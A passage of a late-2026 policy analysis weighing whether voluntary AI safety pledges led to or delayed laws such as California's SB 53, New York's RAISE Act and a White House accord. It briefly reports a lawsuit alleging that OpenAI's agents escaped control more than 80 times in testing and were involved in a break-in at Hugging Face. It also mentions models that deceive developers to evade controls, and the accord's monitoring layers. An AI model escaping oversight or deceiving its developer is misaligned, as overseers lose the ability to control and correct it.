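| Protect unreleased model weights (White House, 2023) | Describe how the company protects them |
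| Publish each major model's abilities, limits and safety tests (White House, 2023) | Publish a report when releasing a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments |
| Have outside experts test models (White House, 2023) | Disclose how far outsiders took part, with no duty to use any |
| Share information about risks with governments (White House, 2023) | Report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days |

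The first row shows the biggest change. A large developer that ignores its own framework now breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For any company with these duties, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The developer still writes the framework and can loosen it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful under those terms.

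SB 53 therefore made disclosure binding and left out the promise that could cost a company a product.

California would probably have passed some law without the pledges, since its legislature had already passed a stronger bill. The pledges seem to have influenced the law's content more than its passage. They gave legislators a template, and developers that already published frameworks had little reason to oppose the law. Anthropic endorsed the law, SB 53, shortly before it passed, arguing that without a legal duty, competition might lead developers to disclose less.

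OpenAI tried unsuccessfully to use voluntary commitments as a substitute for state rules. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Under that proposal, a testing agreement without penalties could have replaced a statute's requirements. California didn't adopt the general exemption.

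### New York follows with a weaker bill than it had passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, one of its sponsors, presented it as a way to hold companies to safety promises they had already made. The bill went further than those promises by banning the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

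Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than SB 53's, and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so compliance can't be measured yet.

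In both states, the legislature approved a stronger bill and the governor settled for a law requiring roughly what the leading developers already did. Critics could fairly argue that the pledges limited how strict the laws became. But both governors also worried about driving away a valuable industry, and Hochul signed in the same month that President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Nobody has shown that either governor would have accepted the stronger bill if the companies had promised nothing.

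Later state laws go beyond the early pledges. According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Illinois now requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California adopted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

### What California has enforced

SB 53 requires companies like OpenAI to follow their own safety frameworks, a duty that can't be much stricter than the frameworks themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks. It replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

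California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December, though it sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws in its caption, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. Neither the caption nor the introduction invokes SB 53. The unfair competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, so lawyers can use it to raise violations of other statutes, including SB 53, but the case as the state presents it doesn't depend on SB 53.

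SB 53 may fit the facts badly. Most of its categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face physically harmed nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, besides seeking a fine, the state has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

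The suit rests partly on OpenAI's promises. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight while not following its own policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI will be liable partly because of statements that created no legal duty when it made them. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and points to the technical reports it has published since.

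The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators detailed information on all of the incidents. The state obtained that number through an investigation that used subpoenas.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord is a single page. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it, including the four layers of control that each company promised:

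1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop it from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
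4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but did not sign, and neither did executives of Palantir and the chipmaker AMD, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 White House commitments. The missing signatures may limit the accord's political effect, because in the survey by Malhotra and colleagues, support for a law fell most when every company in an industry took part.

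The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had promised them before. The accord goes further than SB 53 by calling for an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is weaker on disclosure because it doesn't require companies to publish the audits or report incidents to anyone outside the company.

The text says of later legislation, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This sets no date or condition, and Crowell & Moring read it as stopping short of support for legislation now, though supporters can cite it as an admission that a law may follow. The signers of the 2023 commitments had gone a little further by describing their promises as lasting until regulation covered much the same issues.

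The companies put dates on the four layers on 3 December, in a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce its plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
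| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to get an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these dates, which is an improvement on September. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it little access until the summer and still meet the hiring deadline. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can decide how low to set them. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the accord sets no qualifications or methods for the auditors, and doesn't specify what the board committee should do if an auditor finds a serious danger.

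The signers promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that doing so could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

### The Senate bill that failed the same day

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made reviews before release mandatory. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what it required:

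- a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards
- access for the board to new frontier models at least 45 days before release
- safety plans from developers
- incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected.

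The accord probably didn't stop this bill, although the timing suggests it did. Cruz objected before the White House released the text. According to Roll Call, he argued that the bill gave the board too much power, that Congress shouldn't legislate in haste, and that a federal law must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. A single objection is also weak evidence of how a vote would have gone.

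Congress was already deadlocked on AI legislation. That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled and that no committee would act before the November election. The House had left Washington to campaign. Two weeks earlier, the Republican Rand Paul had blocked a fellow Republican's bill requiring an emergency shut-off for advanced models (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Congress has long failed to regulate technology companies. Warner told reporters, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*).

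So even without the accord, Congress would almost certainly have passed nothing before the election. The accord could still have affected legislation in the weeks after the election, when some senators wanted to take up AI, or in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

The origins of the companies' statement of principles give critics a better argument. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea in a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Johnson has more say than anyone over which bills reach a vote in the House. Outside the White House, he praised the statement, pushed back on calls for regulation and did not commit to any bill.

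This comes close to evidence that the accord forestalled legislation, but Johnson had already opposed rushing for weeks. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he said on 13 September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The accord may have made his position easier to defend without changing it.

Other legislators treated the accord as a beginning. The Republican senator Thom Tillis spoke of bringing the industry together to find out which rules it could accept, perhaps leading to some form of certification. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies about to go public would put safety ahead of their share price. The accord does not seem to have changed either man's mind about a law.

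A similar question arose in June, when President Trump issued his order on voluntary reviews. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told reporters that before the order "we were willing to talk". Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* doesn't explain the remark. Cantwell may have meant that the order made a law seem less necessary, or only that it had damaged relations between the parties.

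In July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that resembles the accord. It would require audits by government-licensed organisations and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill came two months before the accord, so the signers may have borrowed from it. If Congress passes the bill, supporters of the accord may still claim that the accord turned into law.

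Legislators who want to build on the voluntary reviews cannot read the framework behind them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the framework to write binding rules. While it remains secret, the framework gives legislators little of the shared vocabulary that defenders of soft law promise.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

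A company that breaks a promise can face penalties under consumer law even if the promise itself carries none. The Cato Institute argues that public commitments could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to punish AI companies that break them.

American law forbids "deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

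If a signer announced that an independent auditor was checking its controls when it had not hired one, that would be a false statement of fact, which the FTC could easily prove. A case over "robust internal controls" would be much harder, since the company could argue that its controls were robust by its own standards. A company that meant to keep a promise and later dropped it openly would also have a good defence. The FTC's best case would be against a company that kept telling customers it had a safeguard after removing it.

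The main dispute might be materiality, meaning whether the accord was likely to affect customers' decisions. Someone who pays for a chatbot may never have heard of the accord, but a bank that buys access to a model may well care about audits. The signers made materiality slightly easier for the FTC to prove by writing that the four layers would give customers confidence in the technology.

For a first offence of this kind, the FTC usually obtains an order rather than a fine, and can then seek fines if the company breaks the order. Enforcement could turn one company's voluntary promise into a binding duty, but it would also make promises riskier. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the accord, so they can't break it. A lawyer at a company that did sign would prefer the wording of the last December deadline, under which companies "will aim" to hold a board meeting.

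The FTC used this power against false claims of Safe Harbor membership. It has also acted against exaggerated claims about AI products, including DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" and Evolv's weapons scanners. But it has not announced a case against a frontier developer for breaking a promise about the dangers of its models. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the December deadlines, so he knows what the companies promised. However, a case against one of them would embarrass a programme he helps to run.

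### Britain's promised law

Britain is a better test of delay than the United States because its government could have passed a law. Labour won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the voluntary testing agreements with developers were working and that the government would make them legally binding within about a year.

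The British government has not introduced an AI bill, though a parliamentary committee asked for one in September 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all countries to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

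This order makes some sense because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British law alone would have limited reach. But Britain can already regulate any company that sells there, as the EU does. The sequence also has no clear end point, because G20 countries could take years to agree on principles or agree on very vague ones.

Kyle presented the voluntary agreements as a step towards law, but two years later they are still voluntary. The agreements may not have caused the delay. Ministers reportedly put the bill off partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and a dispute over copyright took up much of their time. But the agreements made waiting easier to defend, because the government could point to models its testers had already examined.

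### A federal law that overrides the states

In Washington, the debate over a binding AI law is also about federal pre-emption, in which a federal rule overrides state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order directing government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel those laws by itself. The White House (2026) then proposed a national framework for Congress to enact. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed it or any other general override, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand.

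By June, Republican attempts to quickly override state laws had lost momentum, according to Semafor. OpenAI had begun asking for a federal law that builds on state measures such as Illinois's. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the Senate draft under negotiation in September would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

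Whether such an override weakens the rules depends on what replaces them. A federal power to block a dangerous model would be stronger than anything in SB 53. If Congress instead wrote only the accord's four layers into law and overrode state laws on the same subject, developers would have to hire auditors but might no longer have to publish a framework or report incidents. The accord would then have become law, as its text allows. Anyone judging the pledge only by whether it led to a law would call it a success, even though developers could have to disclose less than California requires today.

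### Which reading fits better

Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, called for much stronger binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Amodei wants:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators inside the companies
- a government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

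He opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

At least one signer didn't treat the accord as a reason to avoid a law. Sacks has a point that Anthropic could gain from rules it already largely follows, especially if they burden its rivals. But even if Anthropic wants a law for selfish reasons, it isn't trying to delay or prevent one. The signers evidently had different aims, and Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, has called it "a start" without endorsing any particular statute.

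The evidence that voluntary commitments led to law is currently stronger than the evidence that they delayed it, but it comes from the states and mostly concerns disclosure. The case for delay rests on a plausible mechanism and a Speaker who found the accord convenient, but the accord is not known to have stopped any bill.

Another year without a federal law would not show whether the accord delayed one, because inaction is likely either way. Suppose a strict law had a 10 percent chance of passing in the next few months without the accord and a 5 percent chance with it. The accord would have halved the chance of a law, yet the chance of Congress doing nothing would have risen only from 90 to 95 percent.

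Bill drafts and lobbying records would be more useful. If the accord is a step towards law, we would expect its signers to support bills that make the four layers mandatory, and legislators to borrow its wording. If it is a substitute, we would expect signers to lobby against those bills or ask Congress to treat signing as compliance, as OpenAI once asked California to do. The clearest sign of substitution would be a bill that lost its mandatory reviews after September and whose sponsors cited the accord as the reason.

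Some of this evidence could arrive soon. The administration's task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, and could recommend legislation or declare the accord sufficient. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must also publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report to it. Legislators could then see whether a legal duty leads companies to report incidents they had previously kept private.
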